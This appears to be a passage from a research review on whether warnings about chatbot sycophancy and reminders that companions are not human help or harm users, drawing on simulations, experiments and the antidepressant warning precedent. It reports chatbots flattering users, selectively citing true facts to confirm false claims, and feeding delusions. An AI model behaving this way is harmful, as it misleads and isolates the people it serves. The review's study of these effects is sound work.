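Informing users made false certainty much less common at every rate, but at some rates it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The table shows those rates.

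| User | Chatbot that may invent facts | Chatbot that reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.1 and above | 0.1 and above |
| Informed | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 and above |

With a chatbot that invents facts, the informed user's risk falls once the rate of flattery reaches about 60 percent, because the flattery becomes obvious and she stops relying on the replies. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50 to 70 percent for leading models, which is close to that turning point. But the estimate comes from medical and mathematical questions, and nobody has established the rate for conversations about a user's personal life.

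### Why each reply still counts

A simplified example shows why the informed user can't ignore a flattering reply. In the simulation, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the right answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the wrong one. A fact that supports a claim is therefore 1.5 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, so each confirming reply multiplies a naive user's odds by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, 12 more confirming replies than disconfirming ones will raise her confidence in the claim above 99 percent.

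Now suppose that the user knows half of all replies are sycophantic. When she states a claim, the chatbot will confirm it if the reply is sycophantic or if an impartial reply supports it. The chance of confirmation is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.7 if it is false. Each confirming reply multiplies her odds by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, so she needs 35 of them, and no contradicting replies, to pass 99 percent confidence. In this illustration she knows the rate in advance, whereas the informed user in the simulation has to infer it.

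The last row of the table assumes that the user states the same false claim ten times and that, as is usual at this rate, seven replies confirm it and three disconfirm it.

| | Naive user | User who knows the rate is one half |
|---|---:|---:|
| Effect of a confirming reply on her odds | × 1.5 | × 1.14 |
| Effect of a disconfirming reply | × 0.67 | × 0.67 |
| Confirming replies needed to pass 99% | 12 | 35 |
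| Confidence in the false claim after ten replies | 84% | 43% |

If a user knows how often the chatbot flatters, one reply that contradicts her belief offsets about three that confirm it, because she can be sure the contradiction was not flattery. On average, her beliefs move toward the truth. But each confirming reply still makes her a little more confident, so a long enough run of them can mislead her.

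Flattery is harder to discount when the chatbot doesn't invent facts. With two facts to choose from, a truthful but sycophantic chatbot can find one that supports a false claim 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if it chose at random. A user who knows that half the replies are selected this way should still multiply her odds that the claim is true by about 1.4 for each confirmation, and 15 confirmations would be enough to convince her. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth is also harder to detect, which would help explain why the informed user did worse with the truthful chatbot than with the one that made things up. A notice that a chatbot cites real sources could therefore be accurate and still falsely reassure users.

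### How much protection understanding could give

The simulation is more encouraging about warnings than the paper's title suggests, because complete understanding would prevent most false certainty in the model. By Bayes' rule, a user who starts at even odds and knows exactly how the chatbot behaves has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99 percent certain of a falsehood, however long she chats. If she has to infer the sycophancy rate, the limit applies to her average risk across all rates, so her risk can be somewhat higher at some of them. A naive user's risk can reach 50 percent. Chandra and colleagues point out, however, that even a very small increase in risk affects many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

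This also helps reconcile the simulation with the experiment in which an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices closer together. A chatbot could improve most users' decisions and still mislead a few badly. Conlon and Schwardmann measured average effects in the experiment, and the simulated informed user also learns from the chatbot on average, unless the chatbot is sycophantic nearly all the time. Chandra and colleagues counted the rare simulated conversations that ended in false certainty.

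The simulated chatbot does not plan ahead, but one that did could take advantage of even a user who knew its strategy. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion and often illustrate it with a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50 percent likely. By choosing what to investigate, the prosecutor can make 60 defendants look guilty, the 30 guilty ones and 30 innocent ones. Even a judge who knows this will convict all 60, since each is as likely to be guilty as innocent.

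If the judge required 75 percent certainty, the prosecutor could win only 40 convictions, ten of them of innocent people. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) applies this reasoning to emotional-support chatbots and concludes that more sceptical users tend to receive more truthful messages. A warning that made users harder to convince might therefore make a strategic chatbot more honest. The chatbot would have to adjust to each user's scepticism, and the user would have to be willing to leave if unconvinced.

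### Where real users fall short

Real users infer the sycophancy rate much less accurately than the simulated user does. In an experiment reported in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with a very sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most could not tell the two apart. One participant noticed that the less sycophantic chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes, but thought the way they had asked might have caused the difference. Nobody had told the participants to look for a difference, so a warning might have helped.

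People can also become overconfident without any open flattery. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule from sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another set. When the sets were random, 29.5 percent of people found the rule. With GPT-5.1 behaving as it normally does, only 5.9 percent did, and their confidence rose about as much as it did among people using a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic.

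Someone who guesses that a rule is "numbers that go up by two" and is then shown 8, 10, 12 has learned little, because that set also fits the true rule. A warning that chatbots tend to agree would not necessarily help them see this. They would need to ask for an example that could prove them wrong. Batista and Griffiths did not test a warning, but their results suggest that a warning should recommend asking for such examples.

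Chandra and colleagues cite chat transcripts of two men who eventually suspected that their chatbot was flattering them, but whose delusions kept growing. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Reporters wrote about these men because things had gone badly, so their cases do not show how often suspicion fails to stop a delusion.

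The limits of perfect reasoning cannot explain the banner trial's results. The trial's chatbot sided with the user throughout, and constant agreement is the easiest kind for the simulation's informed user to detect, so she would have stopped treating it as evidence. Real users who saw the warning still felt about as right as those who didn't, which suggests that something other than a careful weighing of evidence influenced them.

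### Flattery that people see through

People can recognize flattery as insincere and still respond to it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, showed people a department store leaflet that praised their sense of fashion. The store knew nothing about them and had an obvious motive to flatter them. HKUST (2010) reports that people who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the store much more favourably than people who could take their time. Chan and Sengupta concluded that people's quick, favourable reaction persists alongside the more critical opinion they form when they stop to think.

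The favourable reaction also seemed to last longer. In another experiment, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that had not flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54 percent picked the flattering store, compared with 80 percent of those who chose three days later. If warnings about chatbots work the same way, the fall in trust that Ibrahim and colleagues measured straight after a conversation might not last.

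The comparison is limited because at least one of the leaflet studies had only 55 participants, all students, and used a fictional store. The experiments also measured people's opinions of the flatterer, but the more worrying effect of a sycophantic chatbot is on people's opinions of themselves. Nobody appears to have repeated the three-day test with a chatbot.

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) reports an experiment in which 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave sincere praise, flattery or plain feedback. Those in the flattery group knew the praise was unrelated to how well they had done. Compared with people who got plain feedback, they still felt better, rated their own performance more highly and liked the computer more, much as if the praise had been sincere.

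A later experiment by Eun-Ju Lee only partly confirmed this, according to the abstract that Hazel (2008) reproduces in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*. Flattery improved only women's impressions, and only when the computer used text with a cartoon character rather than a synthetic voice. It also made people more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions. Flattery from a machine can therefore please people without persuading them. Today's chatbots may be more convincing because they can praise something specific that the user has just written.

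Chan and Sengupta also found that people who wrote about one of their own good qualities before reading the leaflet were not swayed by it, perhaps because they had less need of praise. A chatbot company could test a similar exercise by having users try it before a conversation about a personal dispute. Unlike most warnings, the exercise would not mention the chatbot.

### Feeling understood

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may influence people by making them feel understood, and their banners did not change that feeling. The best evidence on this comes from the longest study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The researchers assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times over three weeks, or to use no chatbot. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were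 nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

The sycophantic and neutral groups differed in where they preferred to seek advice. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59 percent of that difference, while greater certainty did not explain it. Of the reactions recorded after every conversation, only feeling understood increased over the three weeks, even though the chatbots remembered nothing from earlier sessions. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They often said that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

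The 59 percent figure does not prove that feeling understood caused the change, because the researchers did not vary that feeling on its own. It also concerns where people go for advice rather than whether the advice changes their minds. Feeling understood may therefore better explain why a warned user comes back than why they still believe they were right. It can't be the only influence on whether they come back, because the stronger banners reduced people's intention to return without making them feel less understood.

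A label may reduce the feeling in other circumstances. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, whose title states that AI can help people feel heard but that an AI label diminishes this effect. The label may matter more to someone who would otherwise have thought a human wrote the text than it did to people in the banner trial.

### A warning for somebody else

A user can accept that chatbots mislead people but doubt that it will happen to them. Psychologists call this the third-person effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest it may explain their results but did not test it, and surveys on related questions disagree. In *I see a double-edged sword*, Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans and found that people considered themselves better than others at using ChatGPT critically. The size of this gap depended on how much people thought they knew about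 ChatGPT, but not on how much they actually knew.

By contrast, Fu and Li (2026) surveyed 726 people for *We Are Equally Vulnerable* and found that respondents recognized that they themselves were easily influenced by AI-generated misinformation. People may find it easier to admit that a fake video could fool them than that a compliment could. Neither survey asked about sycophancy or showed anyone a warning. A simple test would be to ask people who had read a sycophancy banner how likely the chatbot was to flatter them, and how likely it was to flatter the average user.

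Users may also think the praise is earned. A user who is confident of being right could believe the sycophancy banner and still conclude that, this time, the chatbot agrees because they are right. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) raises the similar possibility that sycophancy may look like appropriate agreement to people who think what they say makes sense. This is conjecture, because participants in that research rated other people's conversations rather than their own.

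Cheng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that users are swayed because the chatbot seems objective. Their participants often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and flattery had a larger effect on people who considered its source more objective. But the stronger banners made the chatbots seem less objective without reliably changing how right people felt, so correcting that impression may not be enough.

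Flattery is more dangerous to a user who starts out confident, even if she is rational. In the worked example, a user who knows that half the replies are sycophantic needs 35 confirmations to go from 50 to 99 percent sure of a false claim, but only 18 if she starts at 90 percent. People have often made up their minds about a quarrel by the time they consult a chatbot, so a warning may do more good if it comes before then.

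### Loneliness and attachment

The simulation models a user who wants only to know the truth, and leaves out enjoyment of agreement, hurt at criticism and fondness for the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only how beliefs form, and that people in delusional spirals often also spend excessive time with the chatbot and withdraw from others. A user who wants comfort may not care whether what the chatbot says is accurate. In earlier research that Chandra and colleagues quote, one person who recognized a chatbot's flattery described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

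Some users value praise that they know is unearned. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery. Some people lost confidence in their work when they realized that the praise was not a genuine assessment. Others discussed a person going through a divorce who had found ChatGPT helpful although it never challenged her. A warning accurately informs such a user of a drawback that she may be willing to accept.

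The simulated user also has no one else to ask. If a user knows that half the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, one contrary fact from an impartial friend would cancel about three of the chatbot's confirmations. Someone who has stopped seeing friends loses those corrections, and the chatbot may not replace them. In the chat logs of harmed users, Moore and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against a user's belief, and that they attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages. The simulation has no equivalent of this praise, which is about the person rather than the claim.

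The evidence so far does not show that lonely people are more easily swayed. In the three-week study, sycophancy's main effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks. However, the researchers chose which chatbot each person used and erased its memory after every conversation, so participants had little chance to form the kind of attachment people develop with a companion over a year. The chatbots also carried no warnings.

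A notice about accuracy may address the wrong problem for a user who is attached to a companion chatbot, and a reminder that the companion is not human could even add to their distress. A more relevant experiment would recruit people who already rely on a companion and compare a warning about flattery with a prompt to also discuss their problem with a particular friend. The researchers could then record whether users talked to the friend and whether doing so changed their minds.

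## Can a warning make things worse?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that reminding people that their chatbot companion is not human could harm some of those it is meant to protect. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their article as an opinion paper. The article reports no experiment, and nobody has measured whether periodic reminders do more good than harm overall.

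The argument has four steps, and the evidence for them varies in kind and strength.

| Step | Main evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Attached users already know the chatbot isn't human | Interviews and users' online posts | How often they lose sight of it while chatting |
| Reminders may lead them to confide more and grow more attached | Experiments on related questions | Whether reminders change how much companion users confide |
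| Reminders may deepen their loneliness | Users' posts and experiments with AI labels | Loneliness after a reminder |
| In rare cases, reminders may feed a wish to join the chatbot | One young person's final message | Whether a reminder has ever had this effect |

### Attachment without deception

In *Too human and not human enough* (2022), Laestadius, Bishop, Campos-Castillo and colleagues had already analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users. The users generally recognized that Replika was not human. One wrote that "she's not real" but also that the two of them "really" loved each other.

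In the same posts, however, several users mentioned forgetting that Replika was not a person, and others sincerely wondered whether it was sentient. Replika encouraged the confusion by calling itself "real" and "alive". Users also wavered in interviews. In *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026), people often went back and forth between treating the chatbot as a partner and as "just a machine". *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that most Replika users were deeply involved with the chatbot but remained unsure what it was. A reminder could therefore still be useful to some attached users. Nobody can say how many, because these studies relied on small groups of interviewees or on posts that researchers found by searching for words such as "lonely" and "therapist".

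### Would a reminder make people confide more?

Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in chatbots partly because they expect a machine not to judge them or gossip about them, and that confiding strengthens attachment. *It's Only a Computer*, by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, reports an experiment that supports the first claim. The researchers told some people that a computer was controlling an on-screen health interviewer and told others that a person was. Among the 154 people in the final analysis, those who believed it was a computer reported being less reluctant to disclose personal information and trying less hard to make a good impression. Whether a person was really in control made no difference to either result.

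The experiment consisted of one interview and did not measure attachment. It also compared people with different beliefs about the interviewer, whereas a reminder does not change what a typical companion user believes about the chatbot.

There is some evidence that confiding in a chatbot leads to attachment. Nguyen and colleagues found that users expressed dependency after they had disclosed their problems and received support from the chatbot. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a survey of Character.AI users, found that companionship use was more strongly associated with low well-being among people who disclosed more, though unhappy people may have more to confide. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which 25 minutes of emotional disclosure brought people emotional and relational benefits, whether they thought they were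 talking to an AI or a human. People can therefore build a relationship by confiding in something they know is an AI, but knowing this did not increase the benefits in that experiment.

The argument is also somewhat inconsistent. If attached users already know the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. It could still bring that fact to mind at a bad moment, but this seems more likely to sadden them than to make them more open.

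### Would it make them lonelier?

Taenyun Kim, a doctoral student who studies chatbots, expects that a warning would make things worse. In The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), he says that a reminder of "something that I already know" would leave him lonelier. One user in the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied felt "really sad" to be venting to an AI because she had no one else, though no warning had prompted the thought.

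Li and Zhang's *Finding Love in Algorithms* provides broader evidence of this mixture of comfort and sadness, based on more than 35,000 screenshots and posts from the Replika forum. Intimate conversations were associated with more love and, less strongly, with more sadness. Communication breakdowns, which included technical glitches and scripted replies, were associated with sadness more than four times as strongly as intimate conversations were. That estimate is imprecise because breakdowns made up less than 1 percent of the conversations. Still, a reminder in the middle of an intimate conversation could feel much like a scripted reply.

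Laestadius makes a similar point in an interview with Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* Replika users in her research found it especially distressing when the chatbot acted erratically and broke the illusion, and some described feeling suicidal afterwards. But they were reacting to a malfunction or a change in the chatbot's behaviour, which may be much more upsetting than a written warning from the company.

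Experiments show that labelling a message as AI-written can make it less comforting. In one, described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, an AI wrote every reply, but people rated the replies as more empathetic when they were labelled as human-written. But someone who opens Replika already knows that an AI writes the replies and already finds them less comforting for that reason, and the identity banner in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did not make people feel any less understood.

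### The rarest and gravest risk

The most serious claim has the least evidence. Campos-Castillo fears that an isolated person, reminded that a companion does not exist in this reality, might think of leaving reality to join it. UW-Milwaukee reports that a young person who died by suicide expressed a wish to join a chatbot in their final message. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots. Both had repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether other distress caused both.

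None of these accounts links a death to a reminder. They are a good reason for caution with people in crisis, but they can't show how large the risk is or whether reminders add to it.

An ordinary trial also could not rule out that a warning causes serious harm in rare cases. Each group in the banner trial had about 650 people. If they resembled ChatGPT's weekly users, about one person in each group would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Even if nobody in a group came to serious harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 220. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would require a group of about 30,000 people with no cases.

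Laestadius told Kokal that researchers would struggle to get ethical approval for experiments on people in emotional crisis, and that chatbot companies hold the most useful data. She would like the companies to share it with researchers and commit in advance to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

### The boxed warning on antidepressants

The closest precedent is the warning on antidepressants, which may have backfired. In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and teenagers. The agency had pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4 percent of those taking antidepressants had such thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 percent of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. In 2007 the FDA extended the warning to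 adults under 25.

The warning told doctors to weigh the risk against the need for treatment and to watch patients closely, but it did not tell them to stop prescribing. *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) examined what happened next, using records from 11 American health plans. The study compared actual rates in the second year after the warnings with rates projected from earlier trends. It used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts because the records often did not show whether an injury was deliberate.

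| Age group | Antidepressant use | Drug poisonings | Deaths by suicide |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 10–17 | −31% | +22% | No detectable change |
| 18–29 | −24% | +34% | No detectable change |
| 30–64 | −15% | +5% (not significant) | No detectable change |

Antidepressant use fell even among people over 30, whom the warning did not cover. Heavy news coverage may explain this, since many patients and parents would have heard about the danger from television rather than from the label.

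*Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 studies, 11 of which met its standards for research design. Several of these found fewer visits to doctors for depression, fewer diagnoses and less use of antidepressants. Several also found more drug poisonings and suicides among young people. Only one study had checked whether doctors monitored patients more closely, as the FDA intended, and it found no evidence that they did. The reviewers recommended replacing the boxed warning with a routine one.

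Critics have challenged the evidence on suicidal behaviour. Barber, Azrael and Miller (2014), responding to Lu and colleagues, argued that poisonings with psychiatric drugs are a poor measure of suicide attempts because they include accidents and leave out many attempts. They also cited other national data that showed no comparable rise. Lu and colleagues' method assumes that earlier trends would have continued without the warnings, and there was no comparison group of similar young Americans who had not been exposed to the news coverage. Other causes, such as the recession that began in late 2007, are harder to exclude over longer periods. The 2024 review is not fully independent of the 2014 study, since Lu and Soumerai worked on both.

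The fall in treatment is well established. The rise in suicidal behaviour is plausible but disputed, and there is no demonstrated benefit. The warning was meant to make doctors more watchful, but it seems to have led many of them, or their patients, to avoid the drug.

The antidepressant warning is a better guide to risk warnings on chatbots than to notices that tell users they are talking to an AI. It described a risk, not what the product was, and it may have harmed people by leading them to give up treatment, whereas an identity notice might sadden users by reminding them that they are talking to an AI. A prominent warning about dependence could drive away someone who uses a chatbot to get through the night and has nothing to replace it with. The loss might be smaller than with antidepressants, which had shown benefits in trials for some young patients, because the evidence that AI companions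 help is much weaker. Much would depend on whether the warning also led people to better help.

### Reactance

Reactance is resistance to a message that people feel threatens their freedom. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Bushman and Stack found that warning labels made people more interested in watching violent television programmes, whereas labels that only described the content did not. California's statement that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors" could similarly attract a 14-year-old. A plain description of a problem, such as the chatbot's habit of agreeing with users, gives a teenager less to rebel against.

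The chatbot experiments have not found this kind of backfire on average. The two stronger banners in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues made people less inclined to return. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot with an identity notice shifted people's views by 13.1 points, about as much as one without a notice. The shift fell to 6.3 points when the notice also said that the chatbot intended to persuade and showed its instructions. Reactance may even have helped, because people who learn that a chatbot is trying to change their minds can resist the chatbot instead of the notice.

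Those participants had no bond with the chatbot to defend. Someone who considers a companion chatbot their partner might take a warning about dependence as an insult to the relationship.

### False reassurance

A notice could also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe false headlines that had none. They seemed to take the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story. The labels on manipulative messages that Smith and colleagues tested could have the same side effect. If the system labelled nine manipulative messages and missed a tenth, a user might trust the tenth more than they would have without any labels.

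Parents may be easier to reassure than users because they see the safety features but not the conversations. A mother who knows that her son's app reminds him it is an AI, suggests breaks and offers a crisis line could reasonably assume the company has dealt with the danger, and might then ask him fewer questions about it. But the reminder may never appear in a short session, and Benson and colleagues found that models became much less likely to recommend human help when playing a character.

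This concern is reasonable but speculative, as nobody appears to have measured it for chatbots. Researchers could test it easily and with little risk by showing parents the same app with and without its notices, then asking how safe it seems and how closely they would supervise a child who used it. If the notices reduced supervision, the app could state what the notices don't cover. For example, it could say, if true, that the company does not read conversations or alert parents to a crisis.

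### The case for reminders

Supporters of reminders can answer part of the backfire argument with the evidence used to make it. Some Replika users forgot that they were talking to software, and by then a notice at sign-up would have been months old. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders of the system's limits, and of the fact that it is an AI, during emotionally sensitive conversations. The State News reports that a health advisory from the American Psychological Association also encourages developers to build in regular reminders.

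The backfire argument also concerns people who deliberately seek out a companion. It applies less to someone who opened ChatGPT for help with an essay and gradually began confiding in it. Laestadius objects to inserting the same reminder into every conversation, whatever the user is going through, but she told Kokal that a chatbot should never lie about what it is and that companies should not market it ambiguously.

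*The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships*, a theoretical paper that draws on Buddhist psychology, suggests that users should remind themselves that they are interacting with "an AI system, not a companion". A reminder that people choose should provoke less reactance than one that a company imposes, but it would reach only those who already want more distance from the chatbot.

### Wording, timing and pauses

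A more useful reminder might address what attached users are unsure about. In the posts that Laestadius and colleagues studied, some people felt guilty for neglecting Replika, which often told them that it was lonely or had missed them. One imagined her Replika waiting by the phone. A notice saying "This chatbot does not miss you when you are away" would address that guilt, which "You are talking to an AI" does not. It could make logging off easier for some users but hurt others, because feeling needed was part of what made people feel valued.

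Changing the chatbot would avoid some of that hurt. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* recommends that companies avoid guilt-inducing messages and any suggestion that the AI needs the user. It also recommends clear disclosure and prompts to seek offline contact when users report distress, but says safeguards should not deny companionship to lonely people. A prompt to "call a friend" could be painful for someone who has no friends, so it would be kinder to suggest a specific service or group as well.

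UW-Milwaukee reports that reminders are likely to be less harmful in less emotionally intense conversations, and that Laestadius wants research on when to pause them. This seems to conflict with the Undark article, which calls for reminders in sensitive conversations, but the two largely agree on how to handle a crisis. The article says a chatbot that detects signs of self-harm or psychosis should stop mirroring delusions and direct the user to human support. A company could do that and still hold back the reminder that the chatbot is not human until the danger had passed.

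Pausing reminders during a crisis has its own risks. The system must recognize the crisis, and a false alarm could stop reminders for a user who has only had a bad day. A company in New York that delayed a reminder past three hours could also break the law, which sets a fixed interval.

A company could instead show the reminder early. A notice during a lull two and a half hours into a session would satisfy the rule as well as one that interrupted a confession at three hours. The company could randomly assign users to receive the reminder either at the first lull after two hours or at the three-hour mark, then compare the two groups' distress and how many in each sought human help. Every user would still get the required notice, so this trial would raise fewer ethical and legal problems than one that withheld it.

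## Which users heed warnings?

A warning can work well for people at low risk yet fail with those at higher risk. Sundar, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Age-Related Differences in Information Processing Behaviors When Viewing Prescription Drug Labels*, tracked the eye movements of 32 people looking at pill bottles with small coloured warning stickers. The participants over 50 took about three prescription drugs a day and those in their twenties fewer than one, so the older group needed the stickers more. Yet an older participant had an estimated 54 percent chance of looking at a given sticker, compared with 92 percent for a younger one.

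The older group also did worse when asked afterwards which stickers they had seen. But age made no detectable difference to remembering the stickers that people had looked at, so the older participants seem to have missed the warnings rather than forgotten them. With only 32 people, the estimates are imprecise.

### Age, sex and literacy

Older adults may notice fewer warnings than younger adults, but when asked about household products and medicines, they have reported being more likely to take precautions. The effect of age may therefore depend on whether researchers measure what people notice or what they say they would do.

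Sex seems to matter little. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, report that most studies found no difference between men and women. In the few that found one, women were more likely to read and comply with warnings.

Literacy clearly affects whether people understand a warning, but its effect on behaviour is less certain. Research on drug labels supports simple wording, and symbols may help people who read poorly. Sundar and colleagues' sample included only five people at risk of low health literacy, too few to show much. Wogalter and colleagues note that 85 percent of the public should understand a warning symbol under American standards, compared with 67 percent under the international standard. A chatbot company could set a similar pass mark for its notices and test them on 13-year-olds as well as adults.

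### Familiarity and perceived danger

The evidence on familiarity is more consistent. Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* reviews research showing that people who know a product well are generally less likely to notice, read or follow its warnings. When students rated 72 products, familiarity correlated at −0.64 with willingness to read a warning. The correlation was almost the same in a smaller study of flea market visitors.

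Experience with a product can make people less likely to follow its safety instructions, even when they know them as well as new users do. In one experiment that Conzola describes, 40 students who had all used power tools worked with a chain saw. Those who had never used a chain saw followed more of the safety instructions, although both groups recognized the instructions about equally well.

One explanation is benign experience, in which each use without an accident makes the danger seem smaller. People may also do familiar tasks from memory without checking the label, or become so used to the label that they stop noticing it (habituation). Benign experience could be especially misleading with an AI companion, because a user may have hundreds of pleasant conversations before realizing that they have stopped calling their friends.

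Familiarity does not always make people pay less attention to warnings. Smokers remembered more of the warnings on cigarettes than non-smokers did, and familiarity did not significantly reduce people's likelihood of looking for warnings on very hazardous products such as pesticides. In the study of 72 products, the link between familiarity and willingness to read warnings became only marginally significant once the researchers accounted for how dangerous each product seemed. Familiarity may therefore matter mainly because it makes products seem safe. Much of this evidence comes from students rating what they would do, so it is weaker evidence of how people actually behave.

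People also pay more attention to warnings that seem relevant to them. Wogalter and colleagues report that heavy drinkers, young men, and women of childbearing age were more likely than others to notice alcohol labels, and that adding a person's name to a warning increased compliance. But people may notice a warning and still doubt it, as frequent drinkers did with those labels.

Past injury is a less reliable predictor of who heeds warnings. In one study that Conzola reviews, people who had been injured by a product, or knew someone who had, said they would take more care. In another, students who ignored a warning on a power saw were more likely to have been hurt by a similar tool before, perhaps because careless people have more accidents.

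Temperament can also affect whether people heed a warning. In *Individual Differences in Behavioral Compliance to Warnings Representing Varying Degrees of Threat*, Weaver, Gerber and colleagues (2003) asked 112 students to mix what looked like chemicals, with gloves, a mask and safety glasses within reach. When the safety message began with "NOTICE", students who enjoyed risk and novelty used an average of 2.0 of the three items, compared with 2.7 for the other students. When it began with "WARNING", the risk-takers used an average of 2.8.

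In the same experiment, health-conscious students who saw no warning used about one item and the others hardly any, but the researchers reported no such difference among students who saw either message. A warning can sometimes have the most effect on people who would not otherwise protect themselves, at least when complying is as easy as putting on gloves.

### Few answers from the chatbot trials

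In the banner trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recorded participants' demographics and familiarity with AI, which could have shown whether some chatbot users respond more than others. However, they report no separate results for these groups. About 62 percent of the sample were women, and 60 percent were aged 25 to 44.

Even a full analysis would reveal only large differences between users. With about 650 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect an average effect of roughly 0.15 standard deviations. It could reliably show that a banner worked better on one half of the sample than on the other only if the effects in the two halves differed by about 0.31 standard deviations. No banner had an average effect that large on any outcome.

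Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, compared users with different levels of skill. They told some players of the strategy game StarCraft II that an AI had superhuman abilities. Some novices became frustrated or relied on the AI too much, while experienced players concluded that it was unbeatable and settled for smaller goals. This is weak evidence about warnings, because many of the players were computer simulations, only 32 were real people, and the message described the AI's skill rather than a danger.

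### Adolescents

The RAND survey found that many young people ask chatbots for help when upset. It is less clear how well the youngest users remember that a companion chatbot is software, especially during an emotional conversation.

Research on swimming pools suggests that teenagers who already feel safe may not notice a warning. Conzola describes a study of 864 middle and high school students. Some of their schools had a "no diving" sign near the shallow end of the pool. Students who had dived there before were less likely to notice the sign. They also saw less danger in diving and thought they were more likely to dive there in the future, whether or not they had noticed the sign. A taste for risk may explain both their diving and their indifference to the sign.

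If some teenagers resemble the risk-takers in the chemistry experiment, a mild notice may be too weak for them, but a stern one may attract them, just as warning labels attracted viewers to violent television programmes. Purmehdi suggests warning about immediate social consequences instead, since these matter more to young smokers than distant illness does. A chatbot notice could mention losing touch with friends rather than a future risk of dependence.

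The evidence so far cannot show which wording would work. The Stanford experiment measured how teenagers and young adults rated social media warnings, and the school workshop taught pupils to check a chatbot's answers. Neither tested whether a teenager who confides in a companion chatbot would use it differently after a warning.

### Lonely or strongly attached adults

Adults can become attached to general assistants within weeks. For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues deliberately recruited many lonely people. They asked 89 participants to discuss emotional or social matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 carried on as usual. Over five weeks, the first group's reported attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points.

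Gender and previous use of AI influenced how attached people felt and how much empathy they saw in the chatbot. The instructions may have encouraged attachment, since one suggested activity was trying to build a friendship with the AI. About a quarter of participants dropped out. The researchers did not test a warning.

Adults who are attached to a chatbot companion generally know that it is artificial, although some are not always sure. It is unclear whether they would act on a warning about the relationship itself. Heavy drinkers' scepticism about alcohol labels suggests that some would read the warning and disagree with it.

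Averages from other products may overstate how well warnings work for this group. Purmehdi's meta-analysis aimed to measure how well labels prevent harm in the general population, so it excluded studies of patients and addicts. Its average for labels about cutting down or stopping therefore leaves out many of the people who would find it hardest to comply.

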